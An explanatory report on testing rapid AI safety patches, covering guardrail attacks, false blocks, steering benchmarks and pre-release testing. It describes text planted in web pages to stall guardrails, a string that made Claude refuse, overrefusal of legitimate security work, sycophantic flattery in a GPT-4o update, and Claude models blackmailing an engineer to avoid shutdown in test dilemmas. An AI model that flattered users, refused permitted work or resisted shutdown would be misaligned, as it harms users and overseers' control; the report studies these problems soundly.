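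Inserting the text is easier with AI agents because they read web pages and files as they work. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes an attack on guardrails that reason at length about each action an agent proposes. Text planted in a web page or a code file can make the guardrail reason for so long that it uses dozens of times more computing power and time than usual. The agent can't take its next step until the check finishes, so a slow enough check stops the task even if the guardrail blocks nothing.

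A testing tool can cause the same problem as a patch. Anthropic documented a string of characters that made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains how anyone could stop Claude by putting that string in a document. Anthropic had fixed this by May 2026.

### People who rely on the safeguard

Suppose the shop puts a notice under its chat window saying "Our assistant now protects your neighbours' privacy." Its staff might stop reading the conversation logs, and customers might stop reporting odd replies. If the patch misses some requests, the remaining leaks could last longer than before. Road-safety researchers use the term "risk compensation" for a similar idea, in which drivers who feel better protected take more risks.

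For AI guardrails, this effect is best treated as a hypothesis. The Canadian inquiry didn't test it, but did find some of the conditions that would make it likely. The inquiry examined ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It concluded that people were at greater risk of trusting the answers too much because they sounded authoritative and mixed true details with invented ones. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly said that an academic had worked on a certain research project, then confirmed the claim when the investigators asked about it. The inquiry also cited professionals who had checked false information by asking ChatGPT whether it was accurate.

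ChatGPT carried a permanent warning that it could make mistakes, but it was in small grey type at the bottom of the page, below the text box, and the regulators thought many people might not see it. A confident answer is much easier to notice. If an operator adds a visible sign of reliability, such as links to sources, some users will follow the links and catch more errors, while others may take a link as proof that the answer is right. The regulators expected the links in OpenAI's search feature to help users check facts, which is plausible but depends on people opening them.

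Whether lost vigilance could outweigh the benefit of a safeguard depends on how good the safeguard is. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong and u the share of those errors that users fail to catch. The share of answers that mislead someone is e × u, so a safeguard makes things worse overall if

(e_after / e_before) × (u_after / u_before) > 1

OpenAI gave the inquiry figures for GPT-5-Thinking, a later model, on a test that asks for biographies of notable people. Its error rate was 3.7% without web search and 1.0% with it. Reassurance would cancel this improvement only if it led users to miss 3.7 times as large a share of the errors. That would be impossible if they already missed more than 27% of errors, because the share can't exceed 100%.

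If the filter is weak, a much smaller drop in users' vigilance cancels its benefit. Suppose it removes only a tenth of the errors and users had been missing half. The benefit disappears once they miss about 56% of the remaining errors. The risk of false reassurance is therefore greatest when a patch does little but gets a lot of publicity.

Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of people the same answers, with the same planted mistakes, and telling only one group that a safety filter had checked the answers. If that group caught fewer mistakes, the difference would be due to the notice.

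The same concern applies to institutions. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X announced its image curbs, before Reuters had shown how many requests still worked. Both countries may have had other reasons, but most outsiders had no evidence beyond the announcement.

### How to tell whether the patch did it

A failure that appears after a patch may be due to the patch, but it may also appear because users have changed what they ask, the provider has updated the model, or people are looking harder for faults. Testers can find out by running the same inputs many times with and without the patch, keeping everything else the same.

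The shop could test its new sentence on the man who asks whether the scarf he ordered for his sister has arrived. Say the assistant refuses him in 4 of 100 runs without the sentence and in 19 of 100 with it. The difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance would typically move it, is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 100 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 100) ≈ 0.044

or about 4.4 points. A gap more than three times that size is very unlikely to be luck. With ten runs of each version, the engineers might easily have seen no refusals in one and two in the other, which would tell them almost nothing. They should alternate between the two versions as they go, in case the provider changes something halfway through. And they should use many different questions, because a hundred runs of the scarf question only tell them about the scarf question.

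Developers who suspect that two instructions are interacting need to test four versions of the prompt: one with neither instruction, one with each alone, and one with both. Suppose the failure rates are 0%, 1%, 2% and 30%. The separate effects add up to 3 percentage points, so the other 27 come from the combination, and testing each instruction alone would have missed nearly all of the problem. xAI could run this test on the threads from 8 July, using the public instructions as one change and the eleven retired lines as the other. The results would largely settle how much the public instructions contributed.

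Outsiders can do part of this work when a company publishes its prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok the same 41 political questions under system prompts xAI had used at different times. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. Under the 6 July prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

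By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, though its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Random variation would have moved some answers each way, so a shift mostly in one direction is good evidence that the prompts caused it. The reporters also tested a business version that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral.

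This kind of test requires the exact text that reached the model. Someone who replayed the 8 July threads with only Grok's published prompt would have left out the eleven lines that xAI blamed, and might well have found nothing wrong.

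## How much harmless use does a patch block?

A large chatbot receives millions of requests a day, and nearly all of them are harmless. Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can therefore block far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. After an embarrassing failure, the operator adds a filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it stops 950 harmful requests and about 99,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

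Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. Then

share of blocks that are correct = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

The answer depends heavily on p, which the operator doesn't control and often doesn't know. The table shows the same filter facing different traffic.

| Harmful requests | Harmful stopped per day | Harmless blocked per day | Blocks that are correct |
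|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 950,000 | 90,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 99,990 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 | 99,999 | 0.09% |

The number of harmless requests blocked barely changes, while the number of harmful ones stopped falls by a factor of 10,000. This matters for rapid patches because operators release them during a surge in harmful requests. A filter on the public @grok account would have looked accurate at the start of January 2026, when a large share of the requests were for sexualised pictures. If the same filter stayed in place after the surge passed, most of the requests it blocked could be harmless.

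A test can also hide the problem. If the engineers try the filter on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, 99% of its blocks will be correct because half the prompts are harmful.

Most trained filters give each message a score, and the operator can also change the threshold above which the system blocks a message. The catch rates and false-block rates below are invented, but they follow the pattern of real filters, in which each further increase in the catch rate adds more false blocks than the last. As before, 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful.

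| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful stopped per day | Harmless blocked per day | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 60% | 0.01% | 600 | 1,000 | 38% |
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 9,999 | 7.4% |
| Original | 95% | 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.94% |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 990 | 499,950 | 0.20% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the original one stops 150 more harmful requests a day but blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the original to the strict setting stops only 40 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones for each. An engineer rushing to fix a reported failure will be tempted by the strict setting, because the people it would block have not complained yet and most never will.

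These averages also don't show who gets blocked. A patch with a false-block rate of 1% could refuse almost nobody asking about recipes but refuse half of a toxicologist's harmless requests. Most of the mistakes will be on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so testers have to check those.

### How activation steering works

PatchBench, the collection of jailbreaks and similar prompts described earlier, can be used to measure how much harmless use a patch blocks. The patches that Canesse and colleagues tested with it all use activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs.

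As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can find a pattern in these numbers that goes with refusing. One method is to run the model on some prompts that it refuses and some that it answers, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is another list of numbers, a direction that leads from answering towards refusing. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations at chosen layers:

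h′ = h + α × r

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, r is the refusal direction and α sets the strength of the push. If α is too small, the model still answers the harmful request, and if it is too large, the model refuses nearly everything or stops making sense. Setting α to zero undoes the patch. The shop couldn't steer a model rented from another company, because it couldn't access the activations.

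Canesse and colleagues compared four versions. AST adds the same push to every prompt. CAST uses the same push but applies it only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to those of known harmful prompts. AlphaSteer calculates the push from the prompt's activations, using a matrix built to give roughly zero for harmless prompts and roughly r for harmful ones. AdaSteer uses two directions, one towards refusal and one that counteracts it on prompts the model should answer, and sets the strength of both for each prompt.

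### What PatchBench found

Each of the 400 jailbreaks in PatchBench is a failure that the researchers confirmed. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, cut them to 15,314 by removing duplicates and vague requests, and ran each one on eight models. A classifier called WildGuard identified 6,380 unsafe replies that answered the request. Another model ranked these by how harmful they were, and the researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50 per model. Weapons account for 38.5% of the final set and cyberattacks for 36%, and the rest covers crime, fraud and abuse. The models ran without random sampling, so the failures weren't due to chance variation in their replies.

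The main experiment used four small models from different companies, with each model's own 50 failures. Every failure came with its 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours. One failure was a request for ways to silence a pistol with household materials, and a harmless neighbour of it might ask whether silencers are legal in a certain country. The benchmark gives each patched model two scores:

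- Correction is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that the model refuses.
- Preservation is the percentage of the 10 harmless neighbours that it does not refuse.

A model that refused everything would score 100 on correction and 0 on preservation. Each cell in the table lists correction first. The last row is a later check on a much larger model.

| Model | Unpatched | AST | CAST | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer |
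|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout (109B) | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 |

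The unpatched models refused between 18% and 40% of the reworded harmful prompts, though they had answered the originals. Rewording a jailbreak often makes it fail, whether or not the model has been patched.

Every method raised correction a great deal but also reduced preservation. The worst case was AST on Gemma 4B, where preservation fell from 98.8 to 28.4, so the patched model refused more than seven in ten of the harmless neighbours. AdaSteer reached a slightly higher correction score on the same model and kept preservation at 86.7.

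A patch can be fairly precise, at least on some models. The best result was AlphaSteer on Qwen 3B, with a correction score of 92.5 and a preservation score of 94.2. On the same model, AST refused 3.1 points more of the harmful prompts than AlphaSteer did, but also 27.4 points more of the harmless ones.

The patches wrongly refused different kinds of harmless questions. On Llama 8B, most of AlphaSteer's mistakes were on harmless questions with the same form as the harmful request, and it rarely refused a question just because it contained an alarming word. CAST on Gemma 4B refused more of the questions that shared words with the harmful request. An engineer who tested AlphaSteer on Llama only with harmless questions containing alarming words would have approved it and missed most of its mistakes.

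#### The exam that missed it

Canesse and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects that developers often use to check that a change hasn't made a model worse. On Llama 8B, CAST lowered preservation by 26.3 points but the exam score by only 0.07 points. On Gemma 4B, it lowered preservation by 22 points and the exam score by half a point. This is probably because CAST acts only on prompts that resemble harmful ones, and few exam questions do.

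Operators need both tests, because the exam can reveal damage that doesn't show up in the preservation score. The preservation score counts any reply that isn't a refusal, so a wrong or muddled answer to a harmless question still counts as preserved. With AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B lost only 3.4 points of preservation, but its exam score fell from 62.0 to 51.7. Even the good result on Qwen 3B came with a loss of nearly five exam points.

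Preservation can't be applied directly to the 10 million requests, because it is measured on harmless neighbours, which are unusually hard cases. Suppose 1 in 100 harmless requests is that close to a harmful one. A patch with CAST's effect on Llama 8B would then add about 26,000 wrongful refusals a day. That is only 0.26% of harmless traffic, so an operator who saw the figure on a dashboard might think the patch had gone well.

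#### How far the results carry

The four main models have between three and eight billion parameters and are much weaker than the models behind the big commercial chatbots. On the larger Llama-4-Scout, the trade-off remained but the order of the methods changed. AlphaSteer, which had preserved harmless use well on three of the four small models, had the worst preservation of any method, while AST became one of the best at preservation but corrected less. So an operator can't assume that a published ranking of methods will hold for another model.

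The scoring looks sound, since WildGuard matched the majority judgement of three human readers on 92.6% of 202 sampled replies. It missed refusals more often than it labelled other replies as refusals, so the true preservation scores are probably a little lower. The patches had an advantage that most rapid patches lack, because the researchers tuned each one on separate prompts of the same kinds as the test prompts, including harmless neighbours. A patch written overnight from one screenshot would probably do worse.

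### A learned prefix and a weight adapter

Two other lightweight patches show how much the conclusion depends on what the researchers chose to measure. The first is the learned prefix from November 2025, the 50 vectors that Arif and colleagues placed before every input. They first trained the prefix to make the flawed model reproduce a safer model's replies. They then used pairs of replies to train it to raise the odds of the safer model's reply relative to the flawed model's own.

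The learned patch cut the attack success rate on 320 harmful requests from 68–70% to zero on all three models tested. A plain written instruction to be safe reduced it only to 28–57%, depending on the model.

Arif and colleagues never measured how often the patched models refused harmless requests. The models may have refused too many, because this prefix was trained only to produce refusals to harmful prompts, and nothing in the training rewarded answering ordinary questions. Arif and colleagues also reported perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to another model. For each of the three models, the patched version and the safer reference model had the same perplexity to four decimal places. Unless someone copied the figures across by mistake, both were probably giving nearly identical stock refusals. We can't tell from this test whether they would have refused harmless questions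 in the same way.

The MMLU results don't settle this because they come from a different prefix, which Arif and colleagues trained to reduce toxic language. On Llama-3-8B, the share of provocative prompts that drew at least one toxic reply fell from 85.8% to 23.3%, and the MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points. On Aya-23, a multilingual model, toxic replies nearly disappeared, but the MMLU score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

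A third prefix, against gender bias, shows that a patch can also score well by making the model ignore what the prompt says. The patched model stopped using "he" and "she". But when the researchers asked it to continue two sentences about a friend, one who likes the colour grey and one who likes collecting things, both continuations began with the friend being "very social and outgoing" and went on in almost the same words.

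Prefixes can interfere with each other as well. In a separate experiment, Llama-2 with only the toxicity prefix gave toxic replies to 43% of the provocative prompts. Training the same prefix further to reduce bias raised that rate to 58%, even though the researchers mixed in examples from the first task. A third round of training, on refusing harmful requests, raised it to 85%. Averaging three separately trained prefixes instead resulted in a rate of 99%, about the same as the unpatched model. An operator who releases such patches one after another could undo the first without noticing, unless someone reruns the old tests.

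#### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, did measure harmless refusals, and their results are correspondingly less tidy. Their patch is for a common situation in which a company downloads a model that somebody else has adapted for a special purpose, and the adapting has worn away some of its safety training. The researchers go back to the original model, find a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and write it into the adapted model's weights:

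ΔW = λ × v × (vᵀW)

W is one of the model's weight matrices, v is the safety direction (with length 1) and ΔW is the change to W. The formula amplifies the part of that layer's output that already lies along v. With λ at 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, that part grows by 20%. Finding the direction takes a minute or two on one graphics chip, and the same patch then fits many models adapted from the same original. The operator can load or remove the patch.

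Han and Takahashi scored the models from 0 to 100 on refusing harmful requests, refusing help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests and general knowledge. On eight models based on Llama 1B, the patch raised the score for refusing harmful requests from 50.9 to 59.3 on average and lowered the score for accepting harmless ones from 30.0 to 27.9. The acceptance scores are low even without the patch because the test prompts tend to provoke needless refusals. The patch also lowered acceptance on four larger models, with 27 billion parameters, by 7.6 points, while refusal of harmful requests rose by 5.6.

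An older way of applying the direction, which used one direction for all layers at the full strength of 1, blocked far more harmless requests. On the small Qwen models, it raised the cyberattack score by 26.8 points but cut acceptance of harmless requests from 26.3% to 4.6%.

On the same Llama models, a rival patch called SafetyLock gained 5.8 points on harmful requests but lost 13.8 on acceptance of harmless ones. Another rival, RESTA, gained 5.9 points on harmful requests and 1.6 on acceptance. RESTA's small gain on acceptance suggests that a patch can make a model safer without making it refuse more harmless requests.

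The choice of harmless examples also matters. Han and Takahashi built their direction by contrasting harmful prompts with a harmless set that included alarming but innocent questions. Subtracting that set's average may have pushed the models away from answering such questions. When they used everyday instructions instead, the change in acceptance went from −4.8 to +1.2 points on one model and from −4.2 to +4.5 on another, though the second model's safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. They tried this only on two models where the original patch had gone badly, so the approach is promising but not yet established.

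Small differences in these scores are somewhat unreliable. Three AI judges labelled the replies, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. The majority counted one reply as a successful attack even though it began with a statement that it could not assist. Using a single judge could even make a safety gain look like a loss. A change of two points in acceptance may therefore mean little, but a fall of 21.8 points is hard to explain by inconsistent judging.

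### When a wrongful refusal makes people less safe

Some wrongful refusals are dangerous, although discussions of over-refusal often treat it as a loss of convenience rather than a safety problem. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets may ask how many would be harmful, and a poisoner might ask the same question. If 1 in 100 of the 99,990 wrongful blocks concerned an urgent question like this, the filter would block about 1,000 such questions a day, slightly more than the number of harmful requests it stopped. Many people would find the answer elsewhere, but some would lose time.

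Computer security has the same difficulty, because fixing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's account of asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but its safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, which demonstrated the flaw, helped fix it and checked that the fix worked.

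This is one angry person's story, without logs, so we can't tell from it how often such blocks happen. Its argument about attackers is still serious. A criminal can use a model stripped of its safeguards, so blocking a request doesn't always prevent an attack. If nine in ten of the people behind the 950 harmful requests got their answer from another model, the filter would prevent 95 harmful answers a day and still block 99,990 harmless requests. That is more than 1,000 harmless blocks for each harmful answer prevented, up from about 105. Defenders may find it harder to switch models, since many employers restrict which ones their staff can use.

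The usual reply is that some harms are bad enough to justify many false blocks, and the arithmetic supports this up to a point. At 105 to 1, the original filter is worth having if one harmful answer is more than 105 times as bad as one wrongful refusal. That is easy to accept for help with making a nerve agent, even at 1,000 to 1 or far beyond, but not for an insulting limerick. The same reasoning applies to each change in the threshold. Moving from the original setting to the strict one is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least about 10,000 times as bad as a refusal, so a filter can be justified at one setting and not at the next.

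What a user loses from a wrongful refusal matters as much as the size of the harm the guardrail is meant to prevent. In July 2026 a Google executive asked people on X what the company's Gemini app still did badly. According to Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026), Google said that many fixes were in progress but that its guardrails on celebrity likenesses would stay as they were. A strict setting is fairly easy to defend there, because a wrongly blocked user loses a picture, while a wrongly allowed request harms someone who wasn't part of the conversation, as happened with Grok.

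It is harder to defend for poisons or software flaws, where the person refused may be trying to prevent the same harm as the filter. The operator can narrow the filter so that it blocks instructions for making a poison but allows questions about treating one. The operator can also exempt people who show a legitimate reason to ask. Anthropic offers such an exemption for security work, but ./techtipsy complained that applicants must show identity documents, give up any special limits on how long the company keeps their data, and wait several working days for a reply. That process may suit a security firm planning future tests, but it is little use to an engineer who has just found a security flaw in a live product.

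## How is a patch tested before release?

An operator could find many of these problems before its users do. Take the sentence that the shop added to its system prompt, "Never discuss another customer's order". A thorough test of it would go like this:

1. Reproduce the failure. The engineers send the message from the screenshot to the unpatched assistant many times and count how often it gives away the neighbour's details. If it does so in only 5% of runs, they will need 59 clean runs after the patch to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all.
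2. Write new variants of the request. Whoever is writing the patch shouldn't see these until it is finished.
3. Try harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones, as PatchBench does. The man asking about his sister's scarf belongs here.
4. Rerun the tests from earlier incidents. Last month's patch may have stopped the assistant from promising refunds, and the new sentence could undo it. With 20 such tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off about 64% of the time even if nothing is wrong, so the engineers should repeat a failed test before acting on it.
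5. Run the old and new versions side by side on a random sample of last month's real messages and compare the replies.
6. Write down what result will trigger a rollback. The shop might decide to remove the sentence if the assistant refuses 0.5 percentage points more order questions than before, and to switch off order lookup if anyone confirms another leak.
7. Release the patch to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. CrowdStrike, a security company, skipped this kind of staged rollout in July 2024 and crashed millions of computers with one faulty update.

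With scripts ready, an engineer could get through the first four steps in an hour or two. A staged rollout takes longer, and customers who don't have the patch yet can still get their neighbours' details. The shop could reasonably release the sentence to everyone after the first four steps, as long as it completes the remaining comparisons while the sentence is live.

### How many trials are enough?

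Suppose the engineers send 300 new variants to the patched assistant and see no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of 300 clean replies is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest leak rate that is still plausible:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at about 3/n after n clean trials. The shop would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

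Side effects are harder to measure because the assistant refuses some harmless requests even without the patch. To detect a rise in the refusal rate from p₁ to p₂, each version has to answer about this many requests:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the test's power) at 80%.

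| Rise in refusals | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 |

If the shop gets 2,000 messages a day and splits them evenly between the two versions, it will need more than a week to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%. A chatbot with 10 million requests a day could detect the same rise in under two hours with 1% of requests in the test group.

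Engineers who check test results repeatedly as data comes in will get more false alarms. If they check after each of ten equal batches and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. They need either to use a stricter threshold for each check or to check only once, after all the data is in.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, random draws from the requests the system will receive. Running 30 variants ten times each doesn't give 300 independent trials, because runs of the same variant tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to just over 5%.

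The assumption doesn't hold for an attacker, who can search for a wording that works and then reuse it. If 1 in 10,000 wordings gets past the patch, a script that tries 10,000 different ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and the thief can then use it for every address in town. The upper bound is a fair guide to how often ordinary customers will see the patch fail, but not to whether an attacker can get past it by revising each attempt after seeing the reply.

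### Replaying recorded conversations

OpenAI has measured how well recorded traffic predicts a new model's behaviour. The method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes past ChatGPT conversations and replaces the old model's replies with new ones from the model being tested. In a study of GPT-5.4, the researchers compared these forecasts with the model's behaviour after release. For types of bad behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately challenging prompts were correct 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

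One possible reason is that test prompts are often recognizable as tests, and a model may behave differently when it gets one. Real conversations contain fewer signs of a test. The study examined whole models, but the method should suit small patches at least as well, since the patched system is nearly the same as the one that produced the replies in the recorded conversations.

Replay is much better at finding damage to ordinary use than at checking whether the patch stops the original failure. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a sample of 100,000 contains only about ten harmful requests, so the engineers still need the variants they wrote themselves. Replay also doesn't show how people would react to the patched assistant's new replies. A user who is refused, for example, would probably rephrase the question.

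*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains that how much misbehaviour replay catches depends on the number of conversations sampled and on whether the auditing method is sensitive enough to find misbehaviour in the replies. In its studies of the GPT-5 series, OpenAI tracked 20 categories of unwanted behaviour and also looked for new kinds of misalignment. It used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data, and removed identifying details first.

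An operator with no stored conversations could replay public ones. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a collection that users had shared voluntarily. It saw reason to expect worse forecasts from these chats because people may have held back their more sensitive ones, and because the way people use AI has changed a lot since the chats were collected.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

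OpenAI was already testing new models in several ways when it released the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Before a release, it ran automated tests of ability and personality, ran safety tests, and had experienced staff try the model. It then ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this stage of training, reward signals score the model's replies, and training makes the kinds of reply that score highly more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the thumbs ratings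 added to the problem, because people sometimes favour replies that agree with them.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The article reports that engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update and gave the few that scored best to some users. Users preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it flattered people and tried too hard to keep them talking.

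The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some thought the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the channel was outside the formal review, but then the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

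None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. So the managers had only the unease of a few testers to weigh against good scores and happy users, and they released the update. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day.

A larger A/B test would almost certainly not have helped. Many people enjoy flattery, at least for a while, and with ten times as many users OpenAI would only have measured that preference more precisely. The sample-size formula limits errors due to chance, but it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

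Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test override the hands-on checks. That seems right in hindsight, but testers must sometimes feel uneasy about versions that turn out fine. If the managers had agreed on a rule beforehand, such as delaying a release whenever the tone team objects, they would not have had to weigh the testers' unease against the test results with the release already prepared.

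Late on Sunday, once it was clear that something was wrong, OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap. A hacker who claimed to have extracted the new prompt said it told the model to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that an instruction like this might only teach a model to avoid sycophancy when people would notice it. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any test of the new wording or give a measure of how well it worked.

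The 24-hour rollback that followed restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. An operator planning a rollback therefore has to test the old version for the same failure, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test ready.

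### Has OpenAI kept its promises?

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was its testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

OpenAI has since published more about its updates. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model and introduces tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for conversations about mental health. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* covers a 2026 revision of an existing model. For that revision, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use, and for the first time included tests designed for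 users under 18.

It is harder to tell whether a bad result would stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test, though not by a statistically significant amount. OpenAI also checked an online experiment and saw no increase in undesirable replies. It said it would keep monitoring after launch and look into why the two kinds of test disagreed.

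That decision is defensible, but "not significant" means little without the number of test conversations. If each version had 500 and 5% of the older model's replies were unsafe, the newer model's rate would have to reach about 9.6% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead when good results from live users conflicted with a worse sign from elsewhere, but this time it was at least measuring the behaviour it was worried about.

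The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also criticized what the tests measure in *GPT 5.5*, his review of the GPT-5.5 model's safety report. He complained that OpenAI's mental health tests only check whether a reply broke the company's policy, when what matters most is whether it helped or harmed the user. A reply could comply with the policy and still encourage someone to quit their job for a hopeless business idea.

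The commercial pressure also remains. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly because people came back to it every day. There seems to be no public example since then of OpenAI holding back a launch over a behaviour test, though it may have done so without telling anyone.

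### When a patch fits its test

A patch can pass a test because its developers trained the model on cases very similar to those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. As a first fix, the researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave.

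Training on cases like the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour across three tests of this kind only from 22% to 15%. When the training transcripts also included the model's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

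A different set of examples, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma instead of facing one itself, worked better. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, about one twenty-eighth as much text, the researchers got the same improvement on the original tests and the best overall result on an audit. How the model explained its advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

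Kutasov and colleagues also describe a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers call this kind of fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

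They still think it makes sense to train directly on examples of a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. But an engineer looking at one screenshot often can't tell whether the problem is narrow. These changes to a model's training were also fairly slow, and the people making them had time to run audits. A rapid patch usually gets less time and no separate audit, so nobody would notice the difference.

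The same thing could happen to the shop without any training. If the engineers keep rewording their sentence until none of their 200 test requests produces a leak, they will have fitted the sentence to those 200. They could avoid this by setting aside 100 of the requests and using them only once, at the end. If the patch fails that test and they revise it, they will need 100 new requests.

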